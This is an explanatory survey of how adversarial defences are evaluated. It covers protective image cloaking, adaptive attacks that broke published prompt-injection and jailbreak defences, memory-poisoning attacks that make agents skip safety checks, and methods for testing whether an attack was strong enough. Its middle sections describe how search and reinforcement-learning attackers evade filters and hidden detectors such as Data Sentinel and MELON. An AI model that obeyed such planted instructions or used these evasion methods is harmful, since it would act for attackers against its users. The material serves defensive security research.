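Image-cloaking tools use adversarial examples to protect people. Before posting a portrait, the user adds a faint perturbation meant to stop a face-recognition service from identifying them. In this setting, the user is the defender and the company running the recognition model is the adversary.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, describe the defender's task as choosing a small change that turns the photo *x* into *x̃* so that

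$$F(g(\tilde x)) \ne y$$

where *F* is the unwanted recognition system, *y* the identity it is looking for, and *g* anything the adversary does to the photo first. Ordinary compression is one possibility. The adversary can also try to clean the perturbation away or retrain the recognition model to cope with it.

The defender has to choose the perturbation before the adversary chooses *g* and usually can't inspect *F*. Unlike a company that can retrain a broken classifier, someone who has posted a cloaked photo can't change the copies others have saved. If a new method defeats the cloak five years later, all of those copies become recognisable. Testing a cloak against today's recognition services is therefore like testing a classifier against a fixed set of old attacks. Zhang and colleagues find that most research on protective perturbations still tests mainly against adversaries who adapt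 little or not at all.

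## Re-examinations of language-model defences

Designers of language-model defences often test them with a fixed collection of jailbreaks or prompt injections that worked on earlier models. Such a test is oblivious, because the attacks are older than the defence and were not designed to get around it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences and got past all of them, most more than 90% of the time. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

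Nasr and colleagues published the study in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. They come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, two universities and some smaller organisations. They chose the twelve defences to cover a wide range of methods, so these are not a representative sample of the field.

### Four kinds of attacker

Gradient attacks broke most of the image defences, but they are slow and unreliable on text. Nasr and colleagues therefore used four kinds of attacker and tested each defence against the attackers they expected to work best. All four repeatedly propose inputs, score the system's responses and use the most promising inputs to make new proposals.

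- Gradient: the researchers ran GCG, the token-swapping method described in the first section, against one defence only.
- Reinforcement learning: a language model with no safety training writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, five times in each session. After many sessions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it writes more of what scored well. The model also receives the part of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works.
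- Search: a language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. The search can send the target up to 800 queries for each case.
- People: more than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The grades help because most early attempts fail, and an attacker who learns only whether an attempt succeeded can't tell which failures came close.

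### Added prompts and extra training

Three of the twelve defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences, including the first two of these, on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar for its user. A program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, for instance by looking for a sent email. AgentDojo comes with a static attack, a single fixed template. The table compares this attack with the search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also gives the search attack's results on GPT-5 Mini, where the static attack never worked.

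| Defence | Static attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | User tasks completed, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
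| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

Comparison with undefended Gemini shows that three of these defences barely helped even against the static attack, which succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 26% to 28% of the time with Spotlighting, PromptGuard or Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues report static success rates as low as 1% for the prompting defences, but the 1% is for Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist prompt injection. The search attack succeeded against that combination 99% of the time.

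GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success on it by 28 percentage points, which fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. However, they ran the search only once per case, its results varied a great deal between runs, and they expect that a larger budget would raise the rates. (The rate for Protect AI is higher than the rate with no defence partly because the researchers left out attacker tasks that this filter made impossible.)

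Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ, which is meant to stop prompt injections. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that is also trained to stop prompt injections. AgentDojo's static attack reportedly succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

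Search attacks succeeded against ordinary Llama 3.3 70B 100% of the time, so Meta SecAlign's training blocked only about one in 25. The training did slow the attacker down, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

Nasr and colleagues see the same weakness in all three defences as in image classifiers trained on stored adversarial examples, because the defences rely on attacks that their designers generated beforehand.

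### Filters and hidden checks

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that scan what the agent reads for planted instructions. The search attack used each filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary workplace messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also remove a lot of harmless text.

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but Gemini completed only 39% of its tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its remaining robustness if its designers adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms. They still think filters are worth using as one layer of protection, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks with few resources.

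The last two defences depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel instructs a separate model, the detector, to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspect text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has probably overridden its instructions, and the system rejects the text. To evade this check, an attacker needs text that changes what the main model does but still lets the detector repeat the key.

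Nasr and colleagues scored their reinforcement-learning attack on both evading the detector and making the main model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's. Carlini and Wagner had similarly combined an image classifier and its detector into one objective. The resulting text from Nasr and colleagues' attack evaded the detector every time, and the main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about what the attacker could achieve with no defence.

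MELON runs the agent twice. The first run is normal, and in the second a harmless request to summarise the material replaces the user's request. An action that appears in both runs probably came from the material, since the two requests have little in common. If *A* and *B* are the sets of actions in the two runs, MELON raises an alarm whenever they overlap. An attacker who wants action *g* therefore needs

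$$g \in A \quad\text{and}\quad g \notin B$$

On Llama 3.3 70B, a search with no information about MELON happened to find injections that took effect only in the first run, and it succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the search a description of how MELON works, it soon used this to write such injections, and its success rate rose to 95%.

### The human contest

In the contest, contestants tried to plant injections in AgentDojo. The organisers ran challenges with and without each of five defences, on ten models, and at least one contestant succeeded in every challenge. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but the organisers didn't tell them whether a defence was running. They still produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

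Twenty-nine of the scenarios also appeared in the tests of the search attack. At least one person solved each of them, while the search solved 69%. That comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best solved 75% and the other two solved fewer than the search.

The contest's success rates are a poor measure of how much each defence helped. With PromptGuard in place, a larger share of submissions succeeded on five of six models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter probably didn't make the agent easier to fool. The rules rewarded short attacks, so a contestant who found one that worked had a reason to submit many shorter variants, each of which would count as another success.

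### A cheaper adaptive test

Few research groups can organise a contest or train an attacking model for each defence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, describe an adaptive test that needs much less. Their attacker doesn't know which defence is running, or whether there is one, and plants a single text that must work for many different users. If 𝒞 is the set of user requests that lead the agent to read the text *x*, and *g* is the attacker's task, the attacker sees only the number of successes:

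$$S_{\mathcal{C}}(x) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbf{1}\left[\,g \text{ is performed in case } c \mid x\,\right]$$

In each of six rounds, a language model reads a ranking of earlier attack attempts, guesses what kind of defence might be blocking them and writes a new attempt. The table shows results on GPT-4o-mini for prompt-based defences and filters, over 389 combinations of user task and attacker task.

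| Defence | Static attack | AutoDojo | User tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder not to follow planted instructions | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter (a language model removes planted instructions) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
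| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |

AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the static attack because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text, even when an old attack worked better. A real attacker could use either, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate.

PIGuard had the largest gap between the two tests. It deletes sentences that read like instructions, so it removed every static attack. In one of the new attacks, a user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had written a different account number as an ordinary payment detail. PIGuard deleted nothing, and the agent paid the attacker.

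Attacks like this one work best when the user lets the agent take decisions from the material it reads. AutoDojo succeeded against the PIGuard filter 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 31.1% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount. The rate rose to 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, though Ma and colleagues had only 24 such cases. A benchmark made up mostly of fully specified tasks would therefore make PIGuard look safer.

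The choice of model can also make a defence look good. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence tested this way would appear nearly perfect.

AutoDojo's low attack success rates are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Its attack succeeded only 34.7% of the time on undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, which used up to 800 queries per case, succeeded every time on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PIGuard added, the rates fell to 4.6% and 71%. The models and test cases differ, but the attacks also differ in strength, and a defence that withstands six attempts may still fail against hundreds.

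The number of attempts matters for newer models too. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time on their first attempt, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when they had fifteen rounds and could learn from each response. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

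### What gradients and inside knowledge add

For image classifiers, white-box access mostly meant access to the model's gradients. Ma and colleagues also call the attacks by Nasr and colleagues white-box, although those attacks used gradients against only one of the twelve defences, where reinforcement learning did slightly better. The attackers benefited mainly from having a description of the defence and information from inside the system, such as a filter's confidence score or the probability that the target model assigned to a chosen reply.

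*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a white-box attack, GCG, with a black-box attack, TAP, on undefended agents. GCG, with full access to the small open model Qwen3-4B, succeeded 24.1% of the time. TAP, in which one language model writes attacks and another grades them, needed only the agent's responses and succeeded 45.2% of the time. A white-box attacker could also run TAP, so this result shows only that GCG is weak in this setting. Hofer and colleagues blame GCG's unstable optimisation under a reasonable computing budget.

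Attacks built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. TAP worked on GPT-5 about 5% of the time when it could query the model directly, and in 30% of cases at least one of four independent attempts succeeded. A tester who used only transferred attacks would have missed these successes.

Gradient-based attacks can still succeed against training-based defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that adapted one such attack, GCG, to StruQ and to SecAlign, an earlier relative of Meta SecAlign. Attack success (from 0 to 1) was at least 0.80 against StruQ, and 0.46 or 0.88 against SecAlign, depending on the benchmark. The defences' designers had reported values near zero.

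Knowledge of the defence raised the attack success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%, but more information doesn't always help in practice. When Ma and colleagues gave the AutoDojo attack the PIGuard filter's internal scores and the reason each attempt had failed, the attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacking model had started writing text that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent. An ideal attacker could ignore unhelpful information and do at least as well as before, so the drop reflects a limit of this attack. A designer who reports that a "full knowledge" attack failed may therefore have tested a weaker attack than one with less knowledge.

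### Restricting what an agent may do

All the defences described so far are designed to recognise planted instructions or to train the model to ignore them. Others limit what the model can do if it is fooled. Security engineers have used the same principle since the 1970s, when they began placing a small, fixed checking program between users and sensitive data.

Four such defences appear in AutoDojo's tests:

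- Progent has a language model write rules for which tools the agent may use in the user's task. A separate program checks every action against the rules, which the language model can update as the task goes on.
- DRIFT plans the sequence of actions in advance, and a language model judges any departure from the plan.
- CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, before it sees any outside material. A second model reads that material but can't use tools. Before each action, the system checks where every piece of data came from.
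- ROPE also tracks where data came from, and blocks an action if a sensitive detail, such as a payee, came from outside material instead of the user.

With CaMeL, an injection can't add a step to the program because the program is written before the agent reads the injection. ROPE can stop the altered bill from the earlier example, however natural its text looks, because the account number came from the bill. The table gives the higher of the static and AutoDojo attack success rates, and the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

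| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, attacks | GPT-4o-mini, tasks | GPT-5.4-mini, attacks | GPT-5.4-mini, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 63.2% | 1.8% | 73.7% |
| DRIFT | 6.4% | 49.1% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 59.6% | 1.8% | 66.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 52.6% |

Adapting the attack made little difference to Progent, ROPE and CaMeL, but it more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, from 2.6% to 6.4%. Ma and colleagues think this is because DRIFT relies on a language model's judgement while the agent is running, and attackers can influence that judgement in the same way that they can influence a filter's.

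CaMeL had the lowest attack rates overall but usually reduced task completion the most. On GPT-4o-mini, it prevented the agent from finishing more than half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Narisetty and colleagues cite a much smaller reduction reported by CaMeL's designers, who used OpenAI's stronger o3 model and found that it completed 77% of tasks with the defence and 84% without it. CaMeL probably loses fewer tasks with a model that is better at programming, because it relies on the model to write a correct program in advance.

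How much a defence reduces task completion also depends on the tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced the share completed from 46.7% to 6.7% on GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn, but they cite an earlier test in which it stopped every attack and completed no tasks. An agent that does nothing is also safe from injection, so this result does not show that CaMeL is a useful defence. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini still completed 43.3% of tasks, but Ma and several of the same colleagues also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

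CaMeL and similar defences have faced weaker attacks than the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because the agent could plan its actions without reading any outside material in most of their chosen scenarios, so injections were bound to fail. Five of the fourteen researchers had helped to develop CaMeL. The team suggests testing such defences on tasks where the right action depends on outside material. AutoDojo included some tasks of this kind, and on one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it succeeded against Progent in five of 24 such cases (21%), compared with an average of 4.6% across all tasks on that model.

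AutoDojo's attacker was also at a disadvantage against Progent and DRIFT. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks with one auxiliary model in the defence and tested them with another, so they describe the resulting success rates as lower bounds.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a separate adaptive test of Progent on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The static attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they wrote by hand to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one such attack and did not use gradients, and they say the result does not establish that this kind of defence is harder to beat. They also point out that all these systems must decide which sources to trust. If someone tricks a user into pasting hostile text into a request, the system treats that text as the user's own.

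Restrictions can also fail when they don't suit the agent's tools. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent and a simplified gate based on CaMeL on agents that run commands in a computer's shell, and neither measurably reduced attack success. The researchers limit this finding to their own adaptations. One likely reason is that the shell alone can do almost anything, so a rule about which tools the agent may use prevents very little.

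### Checking what the agent did

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tests two defences against the same attack, one that reads suspicious text and one that ignores it. Many agents keep notes between steps, and an attacker may be able to write to these notes, for example through a compromised plug-in. The attack inserts a false note that a safety check has already taken place. The agent then skips the check, for example by adding a medical record without validating its source.

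SENTINEL, a published filter, scores each note against a fixed list of suspicious phrases and formats. Rahman and Kim reworded the false notes by hand to avoid those phrases and formats. Their own defence, Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM), uses a separate log of the agent's actions instead of the notes. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Model | Original notes, no defence | Original notes, SENTINEL | Reworded notes, no defence | Reworded notes, SENTINEL | Reworded notes, PoEM |
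|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 295 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 294 of 300 | 297 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 133 of 300 | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

SENTINEL stopped every original note but gave no protection against the reworded ones. Without SENTINEL, 100% of the original notes and 44% of the reworded notes worked on Llama. The reworded notes' rate was still 44% with SENTINEL in place, so the drop from 100% came from the smaller model being less likely to follow the subtler wording. When Rahman and Kim gave a language model SENTINEL's list, it also wrote notes that got past the filter and fooled the agent. It did so in its first batch of eight for every model tested.

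When the agent wants to skip a check *S* for an item *x*, PoEM looks in its log for an entry recording that *S* really took place for *x*. If there is none, it makes the agent perform the check. Only the agent's own trusted code can write to the log, and every entry carries a code computed from its contents:

$$m_i = \mathrm{HMAC}_k\left(a_i \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, m_{i-1}\right)$$

Here *a* is the action, *x* the item, *s* the step number and *k* a secret key, and HMAC is a standard cryptographic function that nobody can compute without the key. Because each code includes the previous one, changing an old entry breaks the chain. An attacker can write any note, but can't add a valid log entry for a check that did not take place.

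The 300 trials on each model used notes that Rahman and Kim had reworded to get past SENTINEL, not PoEM. PoEM never reads notes, so these trials mainly confirm that it works as designed. Rahman and Kim also tried three direct attacks on PoEM: forging a log entry without the key, relying on a genuine check of a different item, and claiming that the item was exempt. PoEM blocked all three. A simplified version that ignored the item and the chain of codes failed against the first two.

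A system that always repeats the safety check would also block every attack, but it would never save any work. PoEM let the agent skip checks it had already performed, while SENTINEL wrongly discarded some genuine notes, so in the main tests the agent repeated a third of the checks it could have skipped. But PoEM protects only the decisions that a developer connects to it, so an attacker can still use a false note to cause some other harmful action. PoEM also accepts an old log entry even if the item has changed since the check.

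### Why language-model defences are harder to test

Researchers can tell exactly whether an attack on an image classifier worked by checking that the label is wrong and that the change to the image is within the perturbation budget. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that both checks are much harder with language models, and Rando and colleagues independently make the same argument.

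"Harmful" output, the usual target of a jailbreak, has no formal definition, and people disagree about borderline cases. Schwinn and colleagues note that some benchmarks count copying protected text as a security failure, so a model can get a low robustness score because its developer chose not to train it to avoid such copying. Prompt injection is easier to score, since a program can check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an email.

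Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a jailbreak worked. According to Rando and colleagues, many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Judges can also be fooled, and a defence that uses a filter similar to the judge may score almost perfectly because the two make the same mistakes. Nasr and colleagues had a related problem when their reinforcement-learning attack on StruQ learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

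Testers of language models also lose a useful check for faulty attacks. An image attack must be faulty if it fails with no limit on how much it can change the image, but Schwinn and colleagues point out that automatic attacks on language models often fail even with no limit and no defence. Attacking the undefended model first is therefore a less informative control. If an attack succeeds on 60% of cases without the defence, its failure on the other 40% is not evidence about the defence.

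Both groups recommend studying smaller problems with clear answers. Schwinn and colleagues suggest, for example, training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a particular hidden input. The researcher then knows that a successful attack exists and can check whether an attack method finds it. They acknowledge the objection that progress on such problems may not carry over to real systems, where attackers can exploit weaknesses that the simplified problem leaves out.

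Language could also make some defences easier. A chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier has to label each picture correctly in its context. Schwinn and colleagues add that a filter can use the meaning of a request or an answer, which a detector of tiny pixel changes couldn't do, and cite encouraging results from such filters. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, and can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

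Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outsiders would rarely re-examine language-model defences, because the models are expensive to run and breaking a defence takes a lot of manual work. Only eight months later, Nasr and colleagues re-examined twelve defences, but they had the resources of three leading AI companies. AutoDojo needs only six rounds of rewriting per attack, but Ma and colleagues still found the full set of tests too expensive to repeat, so they could not report how much their results vary from run to run.

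## Tests of whether an attack was strong enough

When nobody has re-examined a defence, the main evidence for it is that its designers' own attack failed. Readers then need a way to tell whether that attack could have succeeded. The easiest checks compare the attack's results with one another. More demanding checks involve hiding a weakness in the model and testing whether the attack finds it.

### Sanity checks

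Some results are impossible if the attack is as strong as the rules allow. If a designer reports one of these results, the attack must have missed adversarial inputs. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends checking for the following results.

| Expected result | Reason | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget never lowers the attack's success rate | It allows every change that a smaller budget allows | The search gets stuck, or its settings suit only some budgets |
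| With no limit, the attack always succeeds | The attacker can swap the picture for one of another class | The gradient is useless or the code has an error |
| Many steps do at least as well as one | The attacker can keep the one-step picture | The steps are too large or the gradient is wrong |
| White-box attacks do at least as well as black-box ones | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack on a private copy | The defence masks the gradient |
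| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | An attack that is still improving has not finished | The designers stopped the attack too early |

Published results have failed these checks. AI-Guardian's designers reported an attack that became less successful when they raised its budget, and SABRE appeared to resist 100 steps of projected gradient descent better than a single step.

The guide suggests plotting accuracy against the budget and extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero. Some points on the plot are suspicious even without a comparison. On CIFAR-10, changes of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 make most pictures unrecognisable, so if a classifier is still accurate at that budget, the attack was probably faulty. A typical MNIST digit is within a Euclidean distance of 9 of a digit with a different label, so a designer can't credibly claim that attackers usually need larger changes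 than that.

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is most useful picture by picture. If a black-box attack fools the model on pictures where the gradient attack failed, the tester can look for what those pictures have in common. Even random search can expose a problem. The guide recommends trying a few hundred thousand random samples for each of about a hundred pictures, and says that any success the main attack missed is a sign that the main attack can be improved.

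The number of steps an attack needs depends on the model and on how much the attack may change the input. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks that move each colour value by one level at a time generally finish within 100 to 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and the guide cites one case of a white-box attack that needed a million steps. Carlini and colleagues see little reason to stop early, since few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

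An attack that has stopped improving may still have missed the worst-case image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of projected gradient descent against small clothing-image classifiers. The average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracies, so a smooth curve that levels off is weak evidence of how robust a model is.

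A weak attack can also pass all the checks on the budget. In this invented example, both attacks become more successful as the budget grows, and both reach 100% without a limit:

| Attack success | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible attack | 20% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Designers' attack | 5% | 15% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

If the model classifies every unaltered picture correctly, the designers would report 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 when the true figure is 10%, and they could not detect the error from their own row. A sound defence can also miss items on the guide's checklist, as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues does.

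### Planting a weakness

A tester can learn more by giving the attack a problem with a known answer. The guide advised trying new attacks on deliberately broken models, but an attack may work on a simple one and still fail on a defence that masks its gradient. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues therefore put a known weakness into the defended model itself in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022).

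Their test relies on the structure of most classifiers. All the layers except the last turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into scores for the labels. The test keeps the feature layers, which usually contain whatever makes the defence hard to attack, and replaces the last one:

1. Take a test picture and create 999 random variations of it within the budget.
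2. Create one more variation at the very edge of the budget, with every colour value moved up or down by the full amount. This is the planted adversarial example.
3. Run all these pictures through the defended model's feature layers.
4. Train a new last layer with only two labels, one for the original and its 999 variations and the other for the planted picture. Skip the test picture if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
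5. Run the designers' attack on the new model, starting from the original picture, and record whether it finds any picture with the second label.
6. Repeat this for 512 test pictures. The share of successes is the attack's test score.

If *f*\* stands for the feature layers and *g* for the new last layer, the modified model *h* satisfies

$$h(x) = g(f^*(x)), \qquad h(x_c) = 0, \qquad h(x_b) = 1, \qquad \lVert x_b - x_c \rVert_\infty = \varepsilon$$

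where *x_c* is the original picture, *x_b* the planted one and the last expression the largest change to any colour value. An adversarial example therefore certainly exists within the budget. An attack that can't find one has failed for some reason other than the model's robustness, and its failure against the real defence is not good evidence either.

The test must be too hard to solve by random guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues placed the dividing line between the two labels 99.9% of the way from the nearest ordinary variation to the planted picture. They also measured how often random pictures solved the test. A high score is not evidence that an attack is strong if random pictures solve the test just as often.

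A test can also be too hard, since finding the planted picture may be harder than breaking the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random guessing still does much worse. On one defence, they compared three attacks that left it with 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% robust accuracy. As they made the test harder, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time.

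### What the planted weaknesses revealed

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, including thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all, Mixup Inference and The Odds are Odd. They required a score of at least 95%, and the designers' original attacks scored lower than that for eleven of the thirteen.

Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, so the remaining two were a better trial of whether the test could find new errors. For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues then found an error in the evaluation code. Some layers rescaled their inputs using averages that kept updating during the attack, which changed the model. They froze these averages and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75. The attack then found the planted weakness 100% of the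 time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

The other defence was a detector, which requires two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted picture. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector may rarely flag anything in the modified problem. The inverted version therefore reverses the detector's output, so the attack has to find a picture that the detector would normally flag. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

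The detector's designers had used an attack that ignored the detector. That attack scored 26% on the regular version of the test and 63% on the inverted version. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that also matched the features of an ordinary picture. It scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. One used a sound attack incorrectly, steering pictures away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not expose this mistake because the modified model always starts with the right answer. In the other evaluation, random guessing solved the test more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

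Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they broke the defences they targeted. A low score suggests that a stronger attack may exist, but it is no reason to doubt a successful attack, because the altered pictures are proof that it worked.

Nine of the thirteen improved attacks passed the test, compared with two of the thirteen originals, so a strong attack was about 4.5 times as likely to pass as a weak one. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that an attack is strong, a pass should raise that to about 82%. These figures are rough because they come from only thirteen cases. All thirteen involved defences that fail, so they can't be used to estimate how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust model.

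Testers also have to adapt the method to each design. This is easy for classifiers with an ordinary last layer, but may be hard or impossible for some others, such as classifiers built from generative models.

### Known weaknesses in language models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (2023). They used brute force to find inputs they knew were adversarial, then showed that the text attacks of the time could miss them. They concluded that the failure of those attacks did not prove that a safety-trained model was robust. This kind of test is especially useful for text, where the unlimited-budget check provides little information.

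### Training-time canaries

Jung and Szyller use mislabelled training pictures, which they call canaries, to find where a model is weakest. The canaries resemble a planted weakness, but Jung and Szyller keep the attack fixed at 20 steps of projected gradient descent, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues vary the attack to see whether it is strong enough.

They compared three adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10: that of Mądry and colleagues and two variants, MART and TRADES. Canaries made up 1% of the images in each training set. The last column covers only canaries whose wrong label the model had learned, with changes of up to 8/255.

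| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary pictures | Wrong labels learned | Original labels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

Models with almost the same robust accuracy had widely different recovery rates on the canaries. This comparison is rough because the models learned different shares of the wrong labels, so each model's recovery rate was measured on a different set of pictures.

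Canaries can't replace Zimmermann and colleagues' test because there may be no image with the original label within the perturbation budget. If the attack fails to recover that label, the model may be robust at that point or the attack may be weak.

Jung and Szyller also tried two certified defences. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary pictures and 0.061 for canaries. They found no successful change inside any certified radius, as expected if the proofs are correct.

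### AutoAttack

Designers can avoid some errors by using a standard attack instead of writing or tuning their own. AutoAttack, the most common choice for image classifiers, combines four attacks and doesn't require the user to choose any settings. It runs them in order and gives each one only the pictures that survived those before it:

1. Projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, using the usual measure of error.
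2. The same method with a different measure of error, the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square, the random-patch attack, which needs no gradient.

The difference of logits ratio guards against the fault that made defensive distillation look robust. If *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the attack tries to increase

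$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Suppose a model gives three labels scores of 5, 0 and −5, and the first is correct. The ratio is −5/10, or −0.5. A distilled network might give scores of 500, 0 and −500. The usual gradient would then round to zero, but the ratio would still be −0.5, because multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change it.

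In the RobustBench software tutorial, a defended model kept 58% accuracy on 50 pictures under ordinary projected gradient descent, a basic attack, and 54% under the first part of AutoAttack, a standard one. The difference is only two pictures, but a designer who had run only the basic attack would have reported the higher figure.

### RobustBench's rules

AutoAttack works well only on models with usable gradients, so the organisers of *RobustBench* restrict which defences can enter their leaderboard. They exclude three kinds:

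- Models whose gradient is generally zero, for instance because they round their inputs.
- Models that make random choices when classifying a picture.
- Models that run an optimisation loop for each picture.

These features can produce the shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. The organisers say such defences usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test is reliable for all of them. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard. Its scores cover a selected group, mostly adversarially trained networks, and are weak evidence of how a new kind of defence would perform.

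Designers must also publish a paper and share the trained model, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. If someone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard lists the lower accuracy beside AutoAttack's. These are the lowest known figures for some of the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, with changes of up to 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
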